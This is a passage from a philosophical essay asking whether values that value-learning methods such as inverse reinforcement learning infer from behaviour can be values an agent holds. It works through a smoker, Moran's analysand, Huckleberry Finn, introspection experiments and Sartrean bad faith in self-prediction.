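# Can Values Inferred from Behaviour Be the Values an Agent Holds?

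## The question and the argument

In value learning, an AI system learns what people value instead of having its designers write those values in by hand. Much of the evidence is behaviour, such as what someone buys or clicks on. The system looks for the values that would best explain this behaviour and treats them as the person's own. Philosophers of action have long distinguished predicting what one will do from deciding what to do. That distinction supports the objection that values inferred from behaviour might predict a person's choices very well and still be foreign to that person when they decide what to do.

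A man says that he values his health, but he buys a packet of cigarettes every morning on the way to work. The software assistant that does his household shopping has to work out what he values before it can decide whether to include cigarettes in the weekly order. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) use a similar case in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, that of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit and regretting each cigarette. They point out that a model could predict this person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what the person values.

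### Values, preferences and rewards

An agent holds a value if it treats something as a reason for or against actions when deciding what to do. The smoker holds health as a value if he treats his cough as a reason not to buy cigarettes, even on mornings when he buys them anyway. If he walks to work only because he cannot afford the bus, he behaves as if he cared about exercise, but he does not hold exercise as a value. An inferred value is one that an observer attributes to him because it explains or predicts what he does, whether or not he holds it.

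Economists use the term "revealed preference" for a preference defined by, or inferred from, choices among the available options. Because the man bought the packet when he could have kept his money, they infer that he prefers the packet. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) traces the theory to Paul Samuelson's papers of 1938. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), the theory's promise is that one can infer what people prefer directly from their choices, and even measure how strongly they prefer it. The essay *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* objects to the name because "revealed" suggests that the purchase exposes the man's conscious preference for health as false.

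AI researchers usually represent what an agent is after with a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state or action. A smoker's reward function might add points for a cigarette and subtract some for its price and for a morning of coughing. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed actions and infers the reward function that the agent is pursuing.

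That inference needs an assumption about the planner, the process by which the agent gets from rewards to actions, mistakes included. Evans and colleagues note that most work assumes the planner is optimal apart from random noise. A learner with that assumption can treat one packet of cigarettes as a random mistake, but not a packet every working day, so it will tend to conclude that the man likes cigarettes more than he likes being well.

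IRL is part of a wider project called value learning. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, gives the usual motive for the project, which is that human values seem too complex for anyone to program explicitly. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which credits the phrase "value learning problem" to Soares, separates the task of finding which values are relevant to a decision from the task of estimating how a given agent ranks them. Observed decisions, texts and conversations are all sources for the ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find that IRL shares the assumption that a reward function models human preferences well with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs.

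The most demanding version is called ambitious value learning. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* defines it as using human behaviour to learn an explicit utility function (for this purpose, much the same as a reward function) that captures what humans care about, so that an AI system can pursue it more capably than they do. A system that imitated the smoker would buy cigarettes, but an ambitious learner is supposed to do better for him than he does for himself, so it has to identify which of his purchases are mistakes.

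### "Will I?" and "shall I?"

On his way to the kiosk, the man can ask whether he will buy the next packet and whether to buy it. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, distinguishes such questions by the reasons that bear on them. In her example, a player who predicts that she will lose a match relies on evidence, such as signs that her opponent is better. A player who decides to throw the match relies on whatever she takes to count in favour of losing. Both players expect to lose. Anyone can use the same evidence to predict whether a player will lose, but nobody else can decide for her whether to lose.

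The smoker has good evidence that he will buy cigarettes tomorrow. He bought a packet yesterday and the day before, the kiosk is on his route, and his last attempt to stop ended after nine days. But when he asks himself whether to buy a packet, he thinks about his cough, the price, the pleasure of the first cigarette, and the temper he will be in without it. Yesterday's purchase is evidence of what he will do, but it is hard to see how it could be a reason to do it.

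Writers on this subject often distinguish two standpoints. An agent takes the first-person (deliberative) standpoint when asking what to do and answering with reasons for and against the act. Anyone, including the agent, takes the third-person (predictive) standpoint when asking what the agent will do and answering with evidence. Hieronymi thinks the standpoint metaphor has done harm because it suggests that the two kinds of thinking must be kept separate, when people mix them all the time. If the smoker foresees that he will give in whenever he passes the kiosk, that forecast is an excellent reason to take another street. The labels are safe enough if they only mark which question someone is asking.

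A prediction still cannot replace a decision, and here Hieronymi agrees with the tradition. In another of her examples, a volunteer lets neuroscientists implant a chip that controls the volunteer's thoughts, and the neuroscientists announce that they will send the volunteer for a walk at lunchtime. The volunteer believes them and so predicts the walk, but predicting it is not enough to make the volunteer walk. For the walk to be intentional, the volunteer has to decide to go, and will do so because something seems to count in favour of walking, whereas evidence that the walk will happen does not count in favour of it.

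### The argument in steps

The objection to value learning puts these pieces together.

1. A value learner selects the values that best predict a person's conduct.
2. Conduct reflects habit, weakness, ignorance and pressure as well as the values the person holds.
3. A person deciding what to do consults reasons for and against the act, and does not consult a forecast of his or her own conduct in their place.
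4. So the values that fit a person's conduct may give that person no reason that he or she recognises when deciding.

The inferred values that step 4 describes are alien values. An alien value is one that an observer attributes to an agent, correctly or incorrectly, and that the agent cannot recognise as a reason when deliberating.

Everything on the list in step 2 could influence the smoker's behaviour. He may reach for his cigarettes at the coffee break without thinking. He may resolve each night to stop and give in each morning. He may believe that his brand is harmless, or the foreman may give the good shifts to the people who smoke by the back door. Each of these would help an observer predict whether he will buy another packet, but none of them is a value he holds. A learner that can explain his behaviour only with reward functions will represent all of them as a liking for cigarettes.

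No single text on AI alignment seems to state the whole argument. Step 1 describes what IRL and related methods do. Much of step 2 comes from Evans and colleagues, who list persistent false beliefs, poor planning and inconsistency over time among the ways people depart from optimal behaviour, and stress that these departures are systematic. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that an act can satisfy a momentary preference and later bring regret. It proposes "reflective endorsement" as a further test, in which people judge, by the preferences they end up with, whether they still support what happened or would have preferred a readily available alternative. The smoker might judge buying cigarettes differently at seventy than at the kiosk.

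Step 3 comes from the philosophy of action, from Hieronymi and others who write about self-prediction, mostly without machines in mind. The closest match to the whole argument in the alignment literature is probably the paper by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. They hold that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so bare preferences and utility functions leave out part of what moves people to act. They want models of human choice to include the reasons that guide it. But they mainly argue against using preferences as the standard for aligning AI, and the contrast between predicting what one will do and making up one's mind has to come from the philosophers.

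### Three claims that the argument can make

Someone who puts this argument forward might be claiming any of three things, and they are easy to run together.

One is that behaviour is not enough evidence to identify an agent's values, so a learner may infer the wrong ones. The smoker's purchases fit a man who loves cigarettes and only pretends to care about his health. They fit equally well a man who cares about his health but is addicted, or one who has never understood the risk. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* makes the general point that many different reward functions could explain any observed behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reports that the early IRL algorithms worked out the whole set of reward functions consistent with the behaviour, then used a rule of thumb to pick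 one.

Another claim is that a correct prediction still gives the agent no reason to act. Suppose the assistant has solved the problem of evidence and correctly tells the man at the kiosk that he is going to buy the packet because he has a strong liking for nicotine. He can believe this and still have to decide whether to buy it. If he treats the prediction as settling the question, he seems to be avoiding the decision. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a gambler who does this, and treats it as a kind of bad faith, Jean-Paul Sartre's term for self-deception about one's own freedom. Philosophers draw a similar distinction for attitudes when they contrast learning about one's own state of mind from evidence with avowal, which is stating one's attitude by making up one's mind about its object. More data would not help the assistant answer the claim, because the prediction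 is already assumed to be correct.

The last claim is that adopting an inferred value does not make it the agent's own. Suppose the smoker stops arguing and decides to live by the assistant's description of him as a man who puts cigarettes before health. He now acts on the value deliberately, but he may not hold it. He may only be deferring to the description, as he might follow a doctor's orders without seeing the point of them.

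Some people reject such a description of themselves even while granting that it is partly true. In the comments under *What is ambitious value learning?*, a reader named Lukas writes that he identifies with his considered life goals much more than with "values" such as comfort, romance and the esteem of others, which an observer would infer by putting him in different environments and watching. He accepts that he does care about those things in some sense, but he would alter himself to pursue his explicit ideals better if he could. He likens the inferred values to cognitive biases, which nobody wants to count among a person's values.

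*Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* proposes the rival hypothesis that people get many of their values by treating their own past behaviour as if a coherent agent had produced it, and then adopting that imaginary agent's goals. If so, many of the values people now call their own were first inferred from their behaviour.

Some of the three claims can be true while others are false. If a learner had perfect evidence, the claim about identification would fail, but the other two would be unaffected. A person could also find reasons for an inferred value and come to hold it wholeheartedly, even though the prediction alone was not a reason to hold it.

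### What the inferred values are for

How much this matters depends on who will act on the values. The smoker might use them to guide his own decisions, consulting the assistant's report when he wonders what to do. He is then both the subject of the forecast and the person who has to decide, so all three claims apply to him directly.

The assistant might instead use the inferred values to serve the smoker. It then treats the facts about him as ordinary evidence about what to order. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an everyday example. A robot that watches someone in the morning can learn by IRL that the person wants coffee, and it should then help the person get some, but "we don't want the robot to want coffee". To avoid this, they give the robot one permanent objective, to maximise reward for the human, and let it learn what that reward is. An assistant built this way does not need to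 be motivated by the smoker's values as he is. It does need to identify them correctly, or it will keep sending cigarettes to a man who is trying to stop, and he might also complain that the values it serves are not his.

The remaining possibility is to give an AI system the inferred values as its own motives, so that the robot itself wants the coffee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard this as an obvious flaw in simply copying a human reward function into a machine. But some people want something like it for deeper values. Petersen considers the hope that a superintelligent system might come to share humanity's core values by learning them, and raises a difficulty about how any system could learn its final values, the ones it does not hold for the sake of anything further. Judging one supposedly final value against another seems to require a further standard, and it is unclear where that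 standard would come from. If a machine did adopt inferred values as its own, we would have to ask whether those values give it reasons, as well as whether they give reasons to the people it learned from.

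## A patient told by her therapist what she feels

A person may accept that an inferred attitude is hers and still find that it gives her no reasons. The philosopher Richard Moran describes such a case in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), a book about how people know their own minds. A patient in psychoanalysis feels betrayed, say by a father who died and so abandoned her. Her therapist inferred this feeling from what she said and did, and told her about it. She has gone over the evidence herself and doesn't doubt that she has the feeling. Yet when she considers whether her father betrayed her, she concludes that he didn't, or she can't decide.

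She is like the smoker who believes his shopping assistant's report, and Moran lets us assume that the therapist is right.

### Avowing an attitude and attributing it

If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you will think about armies, alliances and recent crises, just as you would if they asked whether there will be one. The philosopher Gareth Evans made this observation in 1982, and Moran builds on it. A person meets what Moran calls the transparency condition when she answers "do I believe p?" by considering whether p is true, without looking for signs of the belief in her own behaviour.

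One question is still about a person and the other about the world, and anyone who knows that beliefs can be false knows that the answers can differ. Moran's claim is about what people consult when they answer. He treats transparency as a demand on rational agents, who should take the question of what they believe as a question about what to believe. He does not think logic guarantees that they will, since the patient fails to do so.

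Moran calls a statement of one's belief an avowal if it meets this condition. A person who avows a belief commits herself to its truth. A person who attributes a belief does so because it explains someone's behaviour, and she can attribute one to herself without committing herself to its truth. The patient can say "I believe that he betrayed me" as an attribution, but she cannot go on to say "he betrayed me".

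The patient's buried belief conflicts with her considered judgment, because they give opposite answers to the same question about her father. The philosopher Georges Rey proposed a distinction that would make them two different kinds of attitude, "central" attitudes that explain what people do and "avowed" attitudes that they endorse. Moran objects that attitudes of different kinds would not conflict. He also does not think her denial overrules the therapist, because what she avows is itself a piece of behaviour, and so is one item of evidence about her attitudes among many.

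Moran then supposes that the patient knows all her attitudes immediately, without inferring them, and is never wrong about them. He thinks she would still be opaque to herself, like a mind-reader reading her own mind. Even if someone convinced her that her sense of betrayal was groundless, she could still report that she felt betrayed.

This is the estrangement of Moran's title. The attitude persists whatever she concludes about the reasons for it, so she can neither defend it nor give it up by thinking about her father. Further attributions, however accurate, will not help. Moran notes that psychoanalysts usually regard a merely "intellectual" acceptance of an interpretation as a form of resistance. They want what the patient thinks of her father to affect what she feels about him.

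### From believing to valuing

Moran's argument is most convincing for belief, but a value learner tries to learn values. We can start extending the argument to values by considering desires. Someone who wants to change jobs has views about what makes the new job better. If she loses those views, she loses her justification for the desire, and normally the desire too. She may well stop wanting the new job if she learns that it involves heavier lifting in a more toxic building. So she can find out whether she wants the job by thinking about the job.

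Boyle, in *Ethics and the First Person Perspective*, uses the example of wanting to learn the clarinet. Someone might want to learn it because it has a beautiful tone, or because one can play it in the casual manner of Benny Goodman. These reasons are facts about the clarinet and about playing it. A person could instead want it to be true of herself that she learned an instrument, because it would be a pity to die without having done so. Boyle thinks this second desire is one step removed from ordinary wanting, in which people attend to what they might do and hardly at all to themselves.

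Values can work in the same way. A woman who wonders whether she values loyalty can ask whether someone's being her friend is a reason to help him. If she thinks it is, she can avow the value. If she only infers it from bank statements showing that she keeps lending money to friends, she has attributed the value to herself but has not yet considered whether their friendship is a reason to lend.

Some desires, such as thirst, do not fit this pattern, because nobody arrives at them by reasoning. Moran separates them from "judgment-sensitive" desires, which could be the conclusion of practical reasoning even if they seldom arise that way. A man who cannot justify his thirst is not estranged from it. The smoker's craving for nicotine is probably similar. He can take it into account when deciding what to do, as he would a headache, without having to see anything good about nicotine.

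A person can also judge something worthwhile without valuing it, whereas anyone who concludes that p is true thereby believes it. She might think the clarinet, chess and Portuguese are all worth learning and want to learn none of them. Thinking about what is worthwhile tells her what she could sensibly value, which is much more than she does value. Moran himself allows that transparency looks more like an ideal for attitudes other than belief. So a person's failure to find an inferred value by reflecting on what is worthwhile is weaker evidence of estrangement than the patient's failure to find her belief by thinking about her father.

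### Huckleberry Finn's better judgment

The patient's considered judgment seems sounder than the attitude she cannot shake off, but in Mark Twain's *Huckleberry Finn* the considered judgment is at fault. Huck, a boy running away from an abusive home, travels down the river on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Like everyone he knows, Huck believes that helping a slave escape is stealing, and he reproaches himself for wronging Jim's owner, Miss Watson. He looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, fails to find one, and paddles off to do it. Then he meets two slave hunters and cannot go through with it. He tells them that the man on the raft is white, and keeps them away with an elaborate lie that the man is his father and has smallpox. He concludes that he is weak-willed and might as well stay bad.

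In *Praise, blame and the whole self*, Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) call this inverse akrasia. Akrasia is acting against one's own judgment of what is best to do, and it is inverse when the act is better than the judgment. They think readers rightly see Huck as a good boy with his heart in the right place. An observer would infer from Huck's behaviour that he cares about Jim, while Huck would attribute the same behaviour to a lack of spunk. If Arpaly and Schroeder are right, the observer knows Huck's values better than Huck does.

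That depends on what moved him. Jonathan Bennett, who brought the case into philosophy in 1974, thought it was sympathy, which he took to be a mere feeling that involves no judgment about what Huck ought to do. Huck's kindness would then be rather like thirst. Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, reads the case differently. On the raft, Huck keeps noticing that Jim shares his language, his knowledge and his superstitions. He never reflects on this, but he begins to treat Jim as a friend and even, to his own surprise, apologises to him. When he gets the chance to betray Jim, he is reluctant largely because he has come to see Jim as a person. On this reading, he acts for the reason that makes the act right, without knowing that it is the right reason or even that he is acting on it. Arpaly thinks such people are common. She describes a student who waves a copy of Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and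 preaches selfishness, then loses sleep helping his classmates.

Arpaly and Schroeder also argue that an act reflects on a person to the extent that the beliefs and desires behind it are deep and do not conflict with other deep ones. The person need not endorse the beliefs and desires behind the act. This account fits Huck well, but it also applies to less admirable attitudes. If the patient's sense of betrayal goes deep enough, it could count as part of who she is, whatever she thinks of her father.

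Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, doubts that Huck is as ignorant of his own motive as Arpaly supposes. He reads the episode as a conflict between Huck's conscience and a heartfelt motive that Huck already recognises as moral. Twain seems to have seen it this way. For a public reading of the chapter, he wrote an introduction in which a "sound heart" defeats a "deformed conscience". Twain also recalled that, when he was ten, he saw a man kill a slave with a lump of iron ore. Twain believed that the man had the right to do it, but it seemed to him "somehow wrong", though he could not have explained why.

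If Huck is like the young Twain, his concern for Jim is not wholly alien to him, because he feels its pull as a reason even if he cannot defend it. Arpaly answers that her argument does not depend on reading Twain correctly. Holton replies that the mere possibility of someone like her Huck is not very interesting in moral psychology, and that philosophers have failed to come up with realistic cases. He may well be right about the pure case, in which a person acts on a moral reason and has no inkling of it. But Holton's Huck is still a difficulty for the objection to value learning. Whenever he thinks about what he ought to do, he decides against his concern for Jim, so someone who went by his verdict would leave that concern out of his values.

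Conduct can mislead too. Late in the novel, Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's callous and needless manipulation of Jim. Holton prefers to stop reading before that point, but notes that Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, judges Huck much more harshly, largely because of those chapters. An observer's view of Huck's values would depend on how much of the book they had read.

Rudy-Hiller, in *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, imagines a Huck who is just like Twain's except that he overcomes his reluctance and turns Jim in. Deep down this Huck cares about Jim just as much as Twain's does, but anyone watching would infer that he cares more about Miss Watson's property. Rudy-Hiller uses the case against the theory that people are responsible only for conduct that expresses what they truly care about, since this Huck seems blameworthy even though turning Jim in doesn't express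 what he truly cares about.

His argument relies on a distinction between accepting a norm and being in its grip. In one example, a person who has followed a kosher diet since childhood suddenly realises that the rules mean nothing to her. Another example, taken from the philosopher Sripada, is a man whose puritanical upbringing leads him to judge that the pleasures of the flesh are forbidden, although he has none of the desires and emotions that go with caring about chastity. He still takes chastity into account whenever he deliberates. So the values that people deliberate with can also be foreign to them, and a learner that asked this man for his values would get the wrong answer.

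### What people say about their reasons

Huck is fictional, but psychologists have evidence that real people misreport what moves them. The classic source is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They usually varied one feature of a situation, measured whether it changed people's responses, and then asked the people whether it had.

In one experiment, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent, among other things. On average, the word pairs doubled the frequency of the answers they were meant to prompt, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students could remember the pairs but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

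Nisbett and Wilson found their most famous result by accident, after failing to influence shoppers with the smell of the goods. They asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer.

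People also reported influences that were not there. Some students read an extract from John Updike's *Rabbit, Run* that included a description of a baby's messy crib, and others read the extract without the description. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact they reported, yet 86% of those who had read it thought it had increased the impact. Those who had not read it predicted much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their responses by drawing on general theories about what causes such responses, not by remembering what went on in their own minds.

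They were fairly careful not to overstate their findings. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they said that their studies could not show that people are never accurate. They also granted that the shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that other influences might have mattered more than the ones they tested.

Later critics have questioned what the shoppers got wrong. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. On that view, a shopper might know how she compared the stockings without knowing what made one pair look better. *Stranger than Fiction* describes three imaginary shoppers who all say they chose the brightest pair. Sylvia is wrong about the stockings but right that their apparent brightness was her reason. Roberto does not know what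 moved him and makes up an explanation. Swati thinks the interviewer wants her to justify her choice, so she looks for a merit in the pair instead of trying to explain how she came to pick it.

When asked about her preference, Swati looks at the stockings, as Moran would expect. She may be wrong about why her hand went to the right and still be telling the truth about what she values in stockings. The 1977 experiments tested people's explanations of particular responses, which are attributions. They did not test whether people can avow their values.

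*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing knowledge of values. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes such as size or kitchen quality. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the same weights by fitting models to the choices, much as a value learner would, and compared the two sets. The average correlation, where 1 would be perfect agreement, was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. The 147 decision scientists asked to predict the figure for homes guessed 0.44 on average.

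About half the participants in the studies of homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations stayed high when these participants were excluded. Morris and colleagues also paid observers to look at someone else's choices and estimate the weights. The choosers' own reports explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights for homes as the observers' estimates did, and five times as much for films. The choosers apparently knew something that the observers could not see in the choices. Morris and colleagues suspect that they knew it through introspection. But a participant who was asked how much the kitchen had mattered may have considered how much kitchens matter, and answered correctly because the same view had guided the choices.

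When people choose a home to rent, the values a model infers from their choices are mostly ones they would claim. But these were low-stakes choices laid out in tables. Morris and colleagues warn that people may be less aware of what influences their social choices, where they can have motives for not knowing. Huck's choice on the river was a social one, and the patient too might have motives for not knowing what she feels about her father.

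### Values not yet recognised, and values rejected

The shoppers cannot recognise the inferred value as a reason when they deliberate, and in their case it follows that they do not hold it. A learner could predict their choices rather well by giving extra reward to whatever lies on the right. But no shopper would accept being on the right as a reason for preferring a pair of stockings, and nothing else suggests that any of them cares about it.

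Huck is different, at least as Arpaly reads him. He responds to what Jim is like and lies inventively to protect him, but he would presumably have handed over a stolen mule. He seems to treat Jim's personhood as a reason when deciding what to do, even though he would never list it among his reasons. So a value can be missing from someone's explicit deliberation, and the person can still hold it.

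It matters why the value is missing. Huck has not yet recognised the value because he has never asked himself whether Jim's being a person is a reason to protect him. The patient has asked herself whether her father betrayed her, and when she reaches an answer, it is no, so she has rejected the belief on which her resentment depends. If she stays away from his grave out of resentment, an observer might correctly infer that at some level she blames him for dying. But she does not accept his death as a reason to stay away, and it would be odd to serve her by arranging her life around it.

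People can fail to recognise their own values for more than one reason. The review *Self-Knowledge* distinguishes repression, in which people are motivated to keep something out of mind, from the ordinary inaccessibility of much mental processing. Someone who has never noticed a value may be glad to hear of it, but someone who is repressing it may deny it for a long time, which will look much like rejection.

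One way to find out is to give the person the reason rather than the prediction. If Huck were told that he is going to protect Jim, he would take it as further proof of his weakness. It might help him more to hear that Jim is as much a person as he is. If he came to see that as a reason to protect Jim, he could avow a value he had been acting on all along. The patient can likewise reconsider what her father did. If she decides that he did let her down, perhaps by hiding his illness from her, she can avow her anger. If she decides that he did not, the anger may fade, or it may stay and she will be estranged from it in Moran's sense.

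However, a person's rejection of a value does not always settle whether they hold it. If someone had told Huck on the raft that he regarded a slave as his equal, he might well have been horrified. He would have been judging the idea by the standards of a town that had taught him to think of Jim as property, and he had never had occasion to doubt those standards. The patient's rejection rests on what she knows about her father, and it deserves more weight than Huck's because it is less likely to change as she learns more. A few more weeks on the river might have changed Huck's mind.

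## A gambler who predicts that he will gamble

A man has just come into a large sum of money, and a friend asks him what he will do with it. He says he will probably gamble it away at the track. The friend suggests that he save it or spend it on the repairs his house needs. He agrees that either would be better, but says he was predicting what he will do, not saying what he should do, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same.

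The philosopher Stephen White opens *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* with this conversation. Moran's patient could not get rid of her sense of betrayal by thinking about her father, but this man can keep his money by deciding to keep it. White sets aside people whose compulsion leaves them no choice. The man's forecast may well be accurate, but it is odd that he makes one at all. His friend wanted to know what he had decided, and he replies as if the outcome were not up to him.

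### Sartre on bad faith

White calls this a kind of bad faith, after Sartre. In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Sartre argues that each of us has a body, a past and a place in the world that we cannot alter at will, which he calls our facticity. We can also always do something new from where we stand, which he calls our transcendence. Wrathall and von Knobelsdorff (2026), in *‘A Perpetually Disintegrating Synthesis’*, explain bad faith as a flight from responsibility that depends on confusing the two.

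One of their examples is Jones, who breaks up with his partner by WhatsApp. He admits that this was cowardly, then says that he is a coward and this is just who he is. He is right that the act was cowardly, but he talks as if a fixed trait had left him no choice, when he could have told his partner in person. The man with the windfall makes the same mistake before he acts. He does have a record of gambling at the track, but he treats it as if it had already settled where the money will go.

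The man with the windfall may be deceiving himself even though he is frank about his faults. On Wrathall and von Knobelsdorff's reading, Sartre thinks that sincerity is itself a form of bad faith, because a person who tries to be a gambler in the way that a table is a table is running away from his freedom. Other commentators take Sartre to approve of good faith as an attempt to face one's freedom. We don't have to settle that dispute, or accept Sartre's more extreme claim that people are totally responsible for their lives, because the charge of self-deception only requires that going to the track is up to the man.

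The man with the windfall is easy to confuse with Sartre's gambler, who has sincerely resolved never to gamble again. When Sartre's gambler nears the gaming table, he finds that yesterday's resolution does nothing to hold him back and that he would have to make it again. As Hieronymi reads the case, he was treating his decision as something that would settle the future without his having to maintain it. So he expects too much of a decision, while the man with the windfall predicts what he will do when he should be deciding. Both would like the question of whether to gamble to be settled before they reach the table.

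### A forecast in place of a reason

There is a short argument that predicting a choice can't help anyone to make it. Stephen White takes it from Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, who both worked on the theory of rational choice. Suppose you are lying in bed, wondering whether to get up, and you judge that you will probably stay there. Could this count against staying? If it did, and it persuaded you to get up, you would no longer think that you were probably going to stay, and your reason for getting up would have vanished. It can't sensibly count in favour of staying either. You take the choice to be yours, so you take yourself to be able to overturn the forecast. (Forecasts that come true because people believe them raise a further problem.)

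The objection to the man with the windfall is that he can't justify gambling by forecasting that he will gamble, because the forecast leaves open whether to do it.

He would also be hiding his reasons for gambling. If he goes to the track, it will be because he wants the excitement or hopes to double the money, and has decided that this is worth the risk, not because he predicted he would go. His friend could argue with reasons like these, but the gambler keeps them out of the conversation, and perhaps out of his own mind, by talking only about what he is likely to do.

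As White points out, the argument from Spohn and Levi applies only to a forecast of the choice a person is now making. It doesn't rule out the man using the same forecast to decide something else, such as whether to ask his sister to look after the money.

In harder cases, people give up on the best course because they predict that they won't see it through. In one of White's examples, it would be best to call your mother on Mother's Day and be kind to her. But your calls usually go badly, and you can predict that you will end up saying something cruel. Sending an email instead looks responsible. Yet nothing prevents you from calling and being kind, so why isn't the email an evasion too?

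### Marušić on difficult actions

Berislav Marušić has probably done the most to defend the suspicion that such forecasts are evasions. *Belief and Difficult Action* (2012) describes a smoker who has just decided to quit, throws away the cigarettes and moves a dinner booking to the non-smoking section. But a medical journal reports that most ex-smokers try several times, often as many as eight to ten, before they quit for good, and this smoker has no reason to expect to do better than most. Believing "I won't smoke again" therefore goes against the evidence. But if the smoker believes "I'll probably fail", the decision looks less than serious, and it is hard to see why anyone would bother to change the booking.

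Marušić answers that the smoker should believe the attempt will succeed, provided it is rational to decide to quit. He argues that when an action is up to us, we should judge our beliefs about whether we will do it by the standards of practical reasoning. If we rely on evidence to predict what we will do, we treat the action as though it were not up to us.

Marušić still wants people to use the evidence, but differently. Ignoring it would be stupid, he says in an interview with Richard Marshall. In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler imagine someone who hopes to run a marathon that allocates places by lottery. The runner has an 80% chance of getting a place and, given a place, an 80% chance of actually running. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on both. But the runner can sensibly decide to run on condition of winning a place, but not on condition of running. The runner should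 take the second 80% as a sign of how difficult it is to run the marathon, ask whether it is worth the effort, and then train hard or join a training group.

Marušić is just as strict about promises. He tells Marshall that "I promise to try to be faithful to you" rings hollow, because the only way to fail at being faithful is to stop trying. Someone can sensibly promise only to try to meet a friend at two o'clock, since the train may be late, but a person who talks about fidelity in the same way is close to bad faith.

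On this view, the man with the windfall should take his record as a warning about how hard it will be to keep the money, and decide to keep it. He may also stay away from the track. In *Evidence and Agency*, Marušić allows a gambler to avoid casinos on the ground that he would probably give in there. Marušić allows this because the gambler has already decided not to gamble and is working out how to keep to that decision.

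It isn't entirely clear what "difficulty" adds. In the 2012 paper, Marušić says that "difficult", in the relevant sense, means that a person is more or less likely to fail. If so, a gambler who treats his record as evidence of difficulty knows only what he knew when he predicted that he would gamble, but he uses that knowledge differently. That may be enough of a change if it leads him to telephone his sister for help instead of just sighing over his losses.

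The Mother's Day case is more awkward for Marušić, because the caller expects to stop trying rather than to try hard and fail. Stephen White replies on her behalf that she can accept that she will decide what to say when the time comes, and that she will be to blame for it. She only denies that she can settle the matter now, since she thinks she will abandon any resolution she makes before she picks up the phone. I think this reply works, but it doesn't help the man with the windfall, who could put the money into a savings account this afternoon.

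### Pierre and the rule against opportunism

If people are allowed to plan around their own faults, they can also try to profit from them. Suppose a friend has told Pierre an embarrassing secret and expects him to keep it. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and will almost certainly reveal this one eventually. He reasons that he may as well tell it now, when it will raise his standing with the popular crowd.

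Stephen White, who invented the case, wants a rule that permits the Mother's Day email but forbids Pierre from telling the secret now. Each case has a best course (a kind call, or lasting silence), a worst course that the person will probably end up taking if they attempt the best (a cruel call, or a betrayal that gains nothing), and a second-best course (an email, or telling the secret now). On White's rule, a consideration can justify the second-best course only if it doesn't also favour that course over the best one. Sparing your mother's feelings meets this condition, because it is a reason to prefer an email to a cruel call but not to a kind one. Pierre's popularity doesn't meet it, because it favours telling the secret now over keeping quiet as well as over telling it later for nothing. Pierre's duty to his friend had already outweighed his popularity, and he can't make popularity a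 justification again by predicting that he will neglect that duty.

White calls this an anti-opportunism constraint. People may limit the damage their faults do, but they may not treat those faults as a licence to do wrong. It would be just as wrong for Pierre to tell the secret for an unselfish reason, such as cheering somebody up. White allows, however, that the same betrayal could be justified if Pierre tells the secret now because he would otherwise blurt it out later, when it would do his friend far more harm.

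The man with the windfall could easily reason like the first Pierre. He might say that he is going to lose the money anyway, so he may as well lose it on Saturday, when the racing is good. But he has already admitted that an exciting afternoon is not worth the money, and predicting that he will lose it doesn't make the afternoon worth more.

White doubts that his rule rules out every abuse. He describes Patty, who is trying to quit smoking and has an almost full packet left. She expects to fail, so she keeps the packet to save $10 when she starts again. The rule doesn't forbid this, because thrift is no reason to prefer smoking to quitting. But throwing the packet away would improve her chances, so she seems not to take her attempt seriously. White is inclined to say that she should first look for the plan most likely to succeed, and only then consider the costs of failure. He is unsure whether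 to make this a separate rule.

### Reasons, rules and promises

Schwenkler and Bierson, in *Rules, Rights, and Hedges*, agree that Pierre should keep quiet, but explain why differently. They borrow the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's distinction between a reason and a *logos* (plural *logoi*). "You can't move that, it would make the shelf fall down" gives a reason, because it points to a bad result of the act. "You can't castle this turn, it would break the rules" gives a *logos*. A chess player who answered that castling would save a pawn would have missed the point, because the rule removes castling from the moves the player may consider, rather than being weighed against its benefits.

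Rules, rights and promises are all logoi in this sense. They needn't be absolute, since most people think a starving man may take bread without paying. But they exclude acting for certain reasons. If someone else owns a thing, for example, their ownership rules out taking it just because you want it.

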